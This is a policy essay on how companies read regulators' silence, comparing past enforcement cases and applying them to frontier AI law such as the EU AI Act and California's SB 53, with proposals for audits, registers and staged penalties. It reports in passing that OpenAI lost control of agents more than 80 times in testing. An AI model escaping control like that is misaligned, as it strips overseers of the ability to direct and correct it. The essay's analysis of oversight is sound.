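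By August OpenAI was already paying for such safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also paused some work on Astra, an upcoming model that had reached a critical safety threshold. A rule that made its competitors do the same would cost OpenAI little extra and remove some of its disadvantage. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could become a "moat" against smaller rivals. That is less likely while SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because the change would then mostly affect OpenAI's largest competitors.

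The request suggests that a light rule is worth less to a developer after an accident than before. In 2025 a light rule left developers free to decide how much to spend on safety. After July it did not restrain OpenAI's rivals or give OpenAI a demanding standard that it could claim to have met. But a public request commits a company to little, and OpenAI made this one while California was investigating it. The changes that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would add duties for developers, but they would not raise the penalty or have anyone outside the company check compliance.

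Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but limited its commitments under the law. It already had a detailed safety policy, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the new requirements. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, says this second document defines levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. If so, Anthropic has much less to violate than OpenAI. A law that penalizes broken promises gives every developer a reason to promise less, just as New York City's hiring law gave employers a reason not to order audits.

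### Other developers, and New York

The attorney general had announced no SB 53 case against any developer by early December 2026. Critics have accused Google, as well as OpenAI, of breaking its safety promises. On February 12 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and that additional evaluations had confirmed it was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If she is right, and the model was above the computing threshold, Google may have published its SB 53 report a week late, though nobody outside the company can easily check.

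New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Like SB 53, it lost its requirement for outside evaluations before it was final. Illinois has since approved a bill that keeps such a requirement, according to CSIS. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers cannot break it before then, so they can learn nothing from the absence of cases under it.

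## How companies read silence: the cases compared

Regulators were silent for different reasons in nearly every case so far, and their silence ended in different ways.

| Case | How clear the rule was | Whether the regulator announced its tolerance | Reason it gave | Whether outsiders could see breaches | Who else could sue or penalize | How tolerance ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved drugs | Clear, though many makers claimed an exemption | Partly, through priorities published in 2006 | Riskier products came first | Yes | Injured patients | The FDA removed drugs one by one, often after a competitor won approval |
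| Missing trial results | Clear duty, but hard to tell which trials it covers | No | Staff time, and letters usually work | Partly | The NIH, by withholding grants | Letters, but no fines by July 2026 |
| Bankers' messages | Clear for deals, vague for trivial messages | No | None | No | FINRA and the CFTC | More than $2 billion in SEC penalties |
| Upstart's lending model | Unclear | Yes, by letter | Legal uncertainty | Only from what Upstart reported | States and rejected applicants | Upstart gave up the letter |
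| UK advertising auctions | Clear after the ICO's 2019 report | Partly, through a pause with no end date | Complex market, fragile publishers, the pandemic | Rarely | Individuals | Still continuing, though the ICO now checks cookie banners |
| AI training on Europeans' data | Unclear | No | None shared by all regulators | The practice, but not the datasets | Individuals and consumer groups | Some orders and fines, some approvals, and a pending law |
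| Clinical software | Disputed | From 2026, for some products | Less regulation | Yes | Injured patients | A written promise for some products, continued silence on sepsis alerts |
| Laboratory tests | Disputed | Yes, in general terms | Test kits came first | Yes | The Medicare agency, under separate rules | A court struck down the FDA's 2024 rule |
| New York hiring audits | Depends on how the employer uses the tool | No, only an "education-first" approach | No money or expertise, few complaints | No | Nobody under this law, but applicants can sue for discrimination | Still continuing, under a new commissioner |
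| EU general-purpose AI models | Broad duties, with a Code to follow | Yes, with an end date | Time to carry out the Code | Missing training summaries, but not weak safeguards | Nobody else can fine, but companies using a model can complain | Formal requests three weeks after the powers began |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer writes its own framework | No | None | Partly | Nobody under SB 53 | No SB 53 case, but a suit against OpenAI citing older laws |

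Tolerated practices did better where the law was unclear. A court rejected the FDA's claim over laboratory tests, and EU governments want to permit AI training on personal data. Where the law was clear, the makers of unapproved colchicine lost their market and the banks paid. Jaywalking is one exception, because New York legalized it even though nobody doubted it was illegal. The table probably makes silence look more dangerous than it usually is, since few people write about a rule that a regulator has ignored for decades without incident.

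### Five readings of the same silence

A company that sees no enforcement can draw at least five conclusions: the regulator permits the conduct, a penalty is unlikely, nobody has settled what the rule means, enforcement is coming later, or the regulator has no power to act.

Permission is the strongest conclusion a company can draw from silence, and the one least often correct. It is plausible when an authority with power over the matter has examined the conduct and explained why it is acceptable. Meta came close to that position after the Irish regulator and the Cologne court examined its training plan. Makers of clinical software had only the FDA's promise not to enforce its rules against some of their products. If a regulator has written nothing, it may not know about the conduct.

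A company that concludes only that a penalty is unlikely will usually be right for a while, especially if the regulator is short of staff, the fines are too small to justify a long case, and nobody else can sue. Trial sponsors and New York employers who expected no fine were right, but the banks were wrong. Every unrecorded message their employees sent added to the banks' liability, and the SEC could look back several years. A firm in that position should estimate the chance of an enforcement campaign before its liability expires, not just the chance of one this year. If the chance of a campaign starting is 5% in any year, the chance of one starting within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

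Sometimes the meaning of a rule really is unsettled. One good sign is that regulators disagree in public or ask another body for the answer, as Ireland's regulator did before the European Data Protection Board gave its opinion on AI training. The rule's wording must also allow more than one reasonable reading. It did in the case of the drug companies that paid their sales representatives no overtime, and they won by one vote. Arete, the brokerage that had not kept its employees' text messages, had a much weaker argument.

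Enforcement is more likely to follow a date set by a legislature than one a regulator sets for itself. The EU's legislature decided when the Commission could start fining AI developers, and the Commission began using its powers that month. The ICO set its own six-month deadline for online advertising and let it pass. Law firms have often been wrong when they predicted enforcement from an official's speech or a single notice from a regulator.

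A lack of legal power is the hardest reason for a regulator's silence to detect from outside, because a regulator that doubts its own authority has reason not to admit it. Laboratories were right to think their regulator lacked power, at least according to one federal judge, and cigarette makers were right until Congress changed the law. But a company also has to consider everyone else's powers. The EU's AI Act may not cover OpenAI's July tests, but California sued over them.

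### Why firms comply when fines are rare

Many firms obey environmental rules even though regulators seldom inspect them and the fines are smaller than the cost of obeying. The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, and *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests it. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects trusted firms and fines them lightly, but it inspects distrusted firms often and fines them heavily. A trusted firm caught breaking the rule joins the distrusted group, and a distrusted firm that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the trusted group.

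In one version of the experiment, complying cost a player 200 experimental dollars a round:

| | Trusted group | Distrusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per round | 10 | 150 |

Even in the distrusted group, the expected fine was less than the cost of complying, so a player who considered only one round would break the rule. But each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, and a distrusted player who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of rejoining the trusted group. The best plan was therefore to comply until returning to the trusted group and break the rule whenever trusted. A distrusted player who followed this plan would lose about 877 on average over all future rounds, compared with 1,500 for one who never complied.

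The 114 students did roughly that. The theory predicted that the distrusted group would comply 100% of the time and the trusted group never would. The actual rates were 63% and 11%. The students were playing for about $13 each, and a real regulator knows less about firms than the experimenters knew about the game. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold when the regulator does not know each firm's compliance costs.

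Firms' compliance may be less puzzling than Harrington thought. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, studied enforcement data from Norway, where inspections were also rare and fines rarer. Firms often committed minor violations, which the regulator mostly let go, but committed fewer serious ones, for which it credibly threatened harsh punishment. Becker's formula predicts this pattern, but counting only fines would miss the threats. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, in which an agency overlooks some violations to get better compliance elsewhere. If so, a firm that copies a neighbor's tolerated violation may not know what the neighbor did in return.

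The European Commission has created something like Harrington's two groups by promising closer scrutiny of AI developers that did not sign its Code of Practice. A signatory that hears little from the Commission might conclude that enforcement is lax, when it is seeing only how the Commission treats companies it trusts.

### What one fine does to everyone else

In the invented example of the quiet regulator, a single public action against any company changed what every company believed. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found something similar among 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so the researchers could see violations even when no one punished them. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills had 423 violations but received only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

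In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the one fined. In the second year the effect on other mills shrank to about 27%, which suggests that firms gradually stop expecting a fine when they see no new ones. The researchers found no effect from formal orders and notices without a fine.

States might have imposed fines after unusually bad periods, in which case violations would have fallen anyway. The delay before a fine averaged more than five months, which makes this less likely to explain the whole drop. With only 24 fines, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

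The FDA's letters about trial results and the ICO's letters about cookies succeeded, which seems to conflict with the finding about notices. But those letters asked for a single overdue document or website change, whereas a mill has to control its waste every month. There is also little evidence that the letters changed the behavior of anyone who didn't receive one.

Shimshack and Ward assume that mills learn from fines how likely they are to be punished. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked managers directly and found something different. They chose eight serious penalties that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in 2000, each in a different industry or region. Then they telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states.

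Only 42% of the managers recognized the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall some fine against another company, and 63% said such news had led them to act at some point. Most had reviewed their existing programs, and about a third of all the facilities had installed new equipment. But managers who saw a higher chance of punishment were no more likely to have acted, and most of those who guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. This suggests that the managers who acted were not doing so because they had calculated their risk.

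Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of a penalty mostly reminds firms to check their own routines and reassures them that spending money on compliance is not foolish. This could also explain why violations fell at the mills, since a manager who hears of a fine nearby may inspect the equipment without estimating any probabilities. A later EPA review of the research found strong support for the view that enforcement against one firm deters others, whatever the mechanism.

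If reminders matter this much, some of the harm from a regulator's silence occurs without anyone deciding to break the law. Someone skips a check, or the employee who knew about a deadline leaves. Lawyers described a similar problem among sponsors with missing trial results.

Thornton and colleagues warn that their survey took place more than 25 years after serious enforcement of American environmental law began, when many firms already took compliance for granted. They say the survey reveals little about the early years of a regulatory program, when publicized penalties may matter more, and frontier AI rules are still in their early years.

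### How company practice comes to define the rule

When a regulator is silent, companies still have to decide what a vague rule requires. Edelman's *Working law* examines how managers did this with American civil rights law, which prohibits discrimination in broad terms. Virtually all companies now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs.

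Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe in *When organizations rule* how grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies acquired legal weight. Companies first came to see them as signs of compliance, and the policies then influenced what judges thought compliance was. An employer could benefit from having a procedure even if the procedure did little to prevent discrimination.

Employees brought many lawsuits under civil rights law, so it was never silent in the way New York's hiring law was. Silence probably makes it easier for companies to establish their own version of a rule, because nobody contradicts them. When Meta returned to AI training in 2025, regulators and a court accepted clearer notices and a simpler objection form as safeguards. A company can provide both without changing how its models learn. Judges do not always accept the companies' version. The judge in the Texas laboratory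 case gave weight to long-standing industry practice, but the judge in Arete's case did not agree that misconduct was excusable because it was common.

SB 53 explicitly gives large developers this role by letting them write their own frameworks. The longer the attorney general says nothing about how OpenAI interpreted its framework, the easier it will be for other developers to treat a company's own explanation of its framework as the rule.

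### AI developers, and the companies that use their products

There is little direct evidence of how AI companies judge their risk of enforcement. Most research is about what they do to make AI responsible, which is only indirectly related to whether they expect a penalty.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review, covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that employees often cite regulation, including laws not yet in force, when they ask managers to fund responsible AI work, so rules can affect what companies do before anyone enforces them. The argument is most effective in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared employees' concerns, a result the review links to existing privacy law.

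The effect may be shallow. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it, which resembles what Edelman found. The review's search ended in August 2025, a year before the AI Office sent its first requests, and most of the studies drew on American or European employees.

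Developers, who build AI models, and deployers, who use AI products in their own business, have very different information. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and regulators know them by name. The AI Office expects its informal compliance talks with them to continue and perhaps intensify now that it can impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer in such talks can ask what the office thinks, so it may know a lot even when the public sees nothing.

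A deployer usually has no such contact and relies on the company that sold it the product. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies rely on AI. Ten raised the problem of having to put "blind faith" in other companies' compliance. They felt even visiting a supplier would not really show whether its controls worked. Some interviewees also said that companies see fines as an acceptable risk, and that banning an activity would be more effective. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so it shows that some people reason this way but not how many.

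A deployer can easily assume that a product is legal because a large vendor sells it openly, but the vendor may be confident only about its own duties. In New York, the employer is responsible for the audit, so a software company can lawfully sell a tool that the employer then uses unlawfully. Banks that took Upstart's no-action letter as approval made a similar mistake. Sometimes the deployer faces less risk than the vendor. For example, a hospital that uses an unreviewed sepsis alert has less to fear from the FDA than the company that sells the alert.

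A vendor's assurances also can't replace the deployer's own records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to companies that use high-risk AI, says companies will be judged on whether they can show how they used and monitored each system.

Surveys of companies' preparation for the AI Act give mixed results. Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* reported a survey in which 64% of companies had done little or nothing, although 73% thought their systems needed substantial changes. Poland Insight's *EY* (2026) reported that more than 70% of medium and large Polish companies were taking action, up 13 percentage points in a year. The consulting firm EY, which sells help with compliance, was involved in both surveys. The figures don't show whether the inactive companies expected no penalty. They may have lacked money, or expected legislators to postpone the rules, as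 they did with the high-risk duties.

Large companies have more reason to respond to enforcement elsewhere. In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, the odds of having acted on news of a penalty were about three and a half times as high for companies with at least 100 employees as for smaller ones. Deng and colleagues report that support for responsible AI work is harder to get at start-ups because these companies are under pressure to survive. Large companies also have lawyers to follow what regulators do, and more reputation to lose.

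Large companies are better equipped to interpret a regulator's silence, but that doesn't make them more likely to comply. Their lawyers can also find reasons why a rule does not apply, as several New York employers did. Big technology companies kept selling wearables while smaller ones asked the FDA for its view and then had to accept the answer. Small open projects published some of the first training summaries under the AI Act, before Google or OpenAI had published one.

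### Whether silence always erodes compliance

A regulator's silence does not always erode compliance. More sponsors report their trial results now than in the first years of the reporting duty, even though the FDA went almost 19 years without fining anyone.

Trial reporting was easier to sustain than most duties. Large drug companies had staff to do it and would need the FDA's approval again. Campaigners could also use a public database to name sponsors that fell behind.

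New York's hiring law had almost none of these advantages. But compliance did not erode in the usual sense, because most employers never began to publish audits. The same was true of the largest AI developers and their training summaries in January 2026.

Silence therefore seems most harmful when a rule is new and compliance is costly or embarrassing. An established routine can survive years without a fine, especially if it is somebody's job, but companies may not have created one for a new rule. The training summaries will be a good test after August 2027, when older models need them too. If developers that never received a letter from the AI Office publish as readily as those that did, the first requests will have influenced developers beyond their recipients.

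## Keeping frontier AI rules credible with few enforcement actions

The European Commission will probably fine few AI developers in the next several years, and California's attorney general may bring few cases under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Between cases, regulators can still influence what developers infer from the lack of enforcement.

### What is different at the frontier

Only a few companies train the most capable models. At least 12 had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They will all hear of any public action, so one case can affect the whole industry. A year without enforcement is also weaker evidence that a regulator is inactive, because even an active one has few companies to pursue. Silence is less damaging for both reasons. But each case also attracts more political attention. After Brussels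 announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and developers might now interpret the Commission's silence as fear of Washington.

A regulator's silence does more damage where harms are rare but severe. Suppose a developer's weak safeguards create a 2% chance of disaster each year. The developer has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one (0.98⁵), and by then it may well believe that its safeguards are good. A paper mill with weak pollution controls would learn of the problem much sooner from its monthly pollution reports.

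Regulators also depend on developers for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This dependence makes a regulator's silence more damaging, because a developer with something to hide can suppose that the regulator doesn't know.

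Frequent model releases make this problem worse. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and by July was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. If a regulator takes a year to resolve a complaint, it may be ruling on a model that few people still use. By then, the developer may have applied the same disputed reading of its duties to several newer models.

Finally, developers write many of their own duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the law is still unclear on what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. Until an official clarifies this, the developer's own interpretation is the only one available, so the developer benefits when officials stay silent.

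### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out the best-known theory of how to regulate with few penalties. A regulator starts with persuasion, uses penalties only when persuasion fails, and eases off when the company reforms. They picture the options as a pyramid, with conversations and warnings at the wide base, fines further up, and the loss of a license at the top.

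Each level of enforcement suits a different kind of company. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, writes that talking works with companies that want to comply, and penalties work with those that compare the fine with the cost of complying. Some companies can't comply because their managers lack the skill. Fining them won't help, so a nuclear plant run by such managers has to lose its license.

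The theory appeals to small agencies because it saves money. An agency that gives every offender a weak penalty shows the worst of them how much they can get away with. If companies instead believe the agency will keep escalating, most will find it cheaper to fix the problem near the bottom of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expect an agency with severe sanctions available to use them less often.

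Rules can stay credible with few enforcement actions only if the regulator can detect breaches, has steps between a letter and the harshest sanction, and actually takes the next step when a company ignores the last one. The EU has all the steps. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the AI Office's informal talks with developers as "a first tool of choice", and the office can follow them with formal requests, model evaluations, fines and recalls. Under SB 53, California has few options between talking to a developer and suing it.

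Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", which sounds much like SB 53. A company writes its own rules, and the government enforces them if the company doesn't. But in their version the government must first approve the rules. California doesn't require approval, so a developer can write a framework that is too vague to break.

They also worried that friendly talks would let the industry capture its regulator, and wanted citizens' groups to take part in enforcement as a check. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, does some of this work in California, but it has no access to confidential evidence and no right to sue for SB 53's penalties.

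In practice, gradual escalation has proved difficult. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that officials like the pyramid partly because it justifies the professional autonomy they want anyway. Gradual escalation can also be too slow for frontier AI. Braithwaite would normally begin with dialogue even when a nuclear operator flouts its safety duties, though he allows exceptions for compelling reasons. A developer's loss of control over a model looks like such a reason. In less urgent cases, a regulator that escalates one step a year will fall several models behind, so each time it takes a step, it should set a deadline for the next.

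### Who would do the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance unit and 38 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission had proposed 38 additional staff, but the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described these staff as though they were about to start.

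Even with those 38, the two units would have 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted some top technical talent but had yet to hire a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser.

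The office has expertise in some areas. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 outside scientists also advises the office. But one contested case that occupied eight people for two years would take up 11% of the two units' staff.

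Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* notes that California did not create a dedicated regulator for SB 53. The state attorney general is responsible for enforcing it alongside California's other laws.

### Delays with a scope and an end date

A regulator or legislature that wants to give companies time can publish which duty it will not enforce yet, for whom, and until when. Before that date, companies can infer little from the regulator's silence about whether it is active. The EU set such a date for its rule that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. New systems had to comply from August 2, 2026, while systems already on the market had until December 2. By contrast, the ICO set no end date when it paused its investigation, so British advertisers could learn nothing useful from the pause.

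The drawback is that companies may do nothing until the deadline. Four months of unmarked images may be tolerable, but a year's delay in frontier safety duties spans several generations of models.

Companies may also expect a second delay, especially since EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties shortly before most were due to begin. A regulator can't promise that legislators won't postpone duties again, but it can act soon after a delay ends, as the AI Office did when it sent its first requests within three weeks.

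### Stated priorities

Touzet wants the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. Borak (2026) reports in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was already expected to start with issues common to all developers, such as safety and security. If a regulator publishes such priorities, a developer with a minor breach can see that the regulator is working on other issues first and has not given up on the rule.

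Enforcement priorities can also change behavior directly. The FDA's priorities gave makers of unapproved drugs a reason to seek approval before their competitors did.

Companies may neglect whatever is missing from the list. Touzet warns against ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. The FDA dealt with this by reserving the right to act against any unapproved drug at any time. A regulator could make that threat more believable by choosing some of its checks at random, though it would then spend scarce staff time on matters it considers less important.

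### Routine requests before fines

Christoph proposed that the AI Office ask every company that signed the Code of Practice how it was keeping its commitments. Asking all of them avoids singling out any company as a suspect, and it can reveal problems "before those gaps harden into accepted practice". The requests the office sent in August were more selective. The FDA's letters about missing trial results are the best argument for the approach, since most recipients responded promptly without being fined.

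But letters can become less effective. In the study of American paper mills, only fines reduced pollution violations, and formal notices without a fine had no measurable effect. Deng and colleagues also warn that regulation can produce symbolic paperwork if companies lack the capacity to do the underlying work. The regulator also needs staff to read the answers.

A routine request should therefore include a deadline and state the next step. If a developer's answer is vague, the AI Office could ask once more and then test the model itself, since a third request would mostly show that the first two had no consequences.

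### Reasons and a public register

When a regulator closes a complaint without explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no breach, thought the breach too small to pursue, accepted a remedy or lacked the power to act. The regulator could settle the question by publishing one sentence giving its reason. The campaigners who complained to the ICO about advertising auctions wanted something similar.

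The FDA's reply to the petition for fines over missing trial results shows why it is useful for a regulator to explain its enforcement choices. Outsiders learned that the agency gives priority to trials of unapproved products and could debate whether it should. California's attorney general could likewise close the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex with a statement of how he will interpret ambiguous frameworks in future.

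Explaining a decision not to enforce takes lawyers' time and gives challengers something to attack in court, which is partly why agencies avoid it. It may also encourage more breaches, because if the attorney general wrote that a breach was too minor to pursue, every developer could copy it. He could reduce that risk by stating that the conduct was a breach and that he would act if anyone repeated it, so the next developer could not claim to have misunderstood.

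A public register of complaints would help while they are still open. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the group behind the trial-results petition, asked the FDA to publish its warning letters, and the agency did. Before that, the FDA had looked inactive even when it was sending letters. A register for frontier AI could go further and list each complaint's date, its status and the duty concerned.

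Confidentiality is the main obstacle to a public register of complaints. The AI Office has promised confidentiality for what it receives through its complaint and whistleblower tools. Because there are so few developers, even a brief entry about an unreleased model might expose the employee who reported it. Competitors could also file weak complaints to get a rival onto the list. The office could leave out company names until it takes a formal step, and list only complaints that survive an initial check. The public would learn less about any one company, but developers would still see that the office had cases in progress. The register would also show any backlog, which might embarrass the office but would be useful to whoever sets its budget.

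### Outside auditors

If independent experts regularly examined developers, a regulator that rarely took enforcement action would no longer be the only one checking them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to confidential information so they can check a company's safety claims. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the second, which it recommends that leading developers reach soon, relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

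The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks as limited, with no standardized external audits, so there is plenty of room for more. A second review can find potential violations that the first missed. Under New York's hiring law, the State Comptroller's staff identified far more of them than the city had at the same companies.

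It also shows how audits go wrong, since many of those violations concerned the audits themselves. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, and create a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These safeguards are sensible, but the new body would compete with the AI Office for the same scarce experts. Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the model, so a yearly report would not be enough.

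*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes that private bodies, supervised by the government, certify developers, who would then receive some protection from lawsuits. The state could then avoid having to build a large agency. But this would also make a lenient certifier more dangerous, because lawsuits might no longer catch the problems it missed.

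### The case against early penalties

Many people who want safe AI think regulators should be slow to fine companies, and their best argument is that quick fines would make companies less candid. OpenAI's own safety report supplied much of the evidence for the claim that it had broken its framework, and OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If disclosures like these lead straight to fines, other companies' lawyers will advise defining incidents narrowly and writing less down. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that incident reporting may work better when it comes with safe harbors or other incentives to report.

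Early penalties could also lock in immature standards. Researchers don't yet know how well safety frameworks work. If a regulator fined a developer for omitting a particular test, every other developer would adopt that test for legal safety, whether or not it was any good. Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles and having regulators closely watch how companies apply them, perhaps even from inside the developers' offices. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that even the best governance can reduce risk but not eliminate it, so regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure.

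Enforcement also burdens small agencies. Developers can afford more lawyers than the AI Office has enforcement staff, and losing an early case might weaken the rule for everyone.

These are strong reasons not to fine a developer for an accident that it promptly reported, or for a reasonable choice among unproven safeguards. They are much weaker when a developer ignores a formal request or never publishes its training summary, because it has not been candid and a fine would not punish it for candor. The EU has had a template for the summary since 2025, and proving that a summary is missing takes much less work than an investigation that occupies eight people for two years. Leniency can also discourage candor. If a regulator treats a company that hides its incidents no worse than one that reports them, only the company that reports them suffers the bad publicity.

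It is less clear how quickly regulators must act. Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She helped organize an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers. Its signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to CERNAI, a research center at the University of Pavia. Christoph thinks large platforms took the EU's Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission open proceedings, although it fined nobody in the first year. He gives no measurements, but if he is right, regulators need to act visibly early on and can take longer to impose fines.

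### Penalties for misleading statements first

There is a good case for aiming the first fines at developers that mislead the regulator. Christoph doesn't propose this order, but he calls the power to demand information the foundation of the AI Office's enforcement, because without reliable answers the Office cannot judge anything else. A case about a false answer also avoids relying on the immature standards, because the regulator can show what the company said and what was true without deciding how safe a model should be.

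American air pollution enforcement already works somewhat like this, since it treats falsified reports much more severely than violations companies report themselves. California's suit against OpenAI is also based partly on claims of deception, though these concern what the company told the public.

A company can avoid making false statements by saying very little. Anthropic's separate, thinner document for SB 53 suggests that developers might do this. The EU is better protected because the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer as well as a false one. California's law penalizes false statements but lets each developer decide how much to promise. Unless the legislature sets minimum commitments for frameworks, tougher penalties for misleading statements could lead developers to write accurate frameworks that promise almost nothing.
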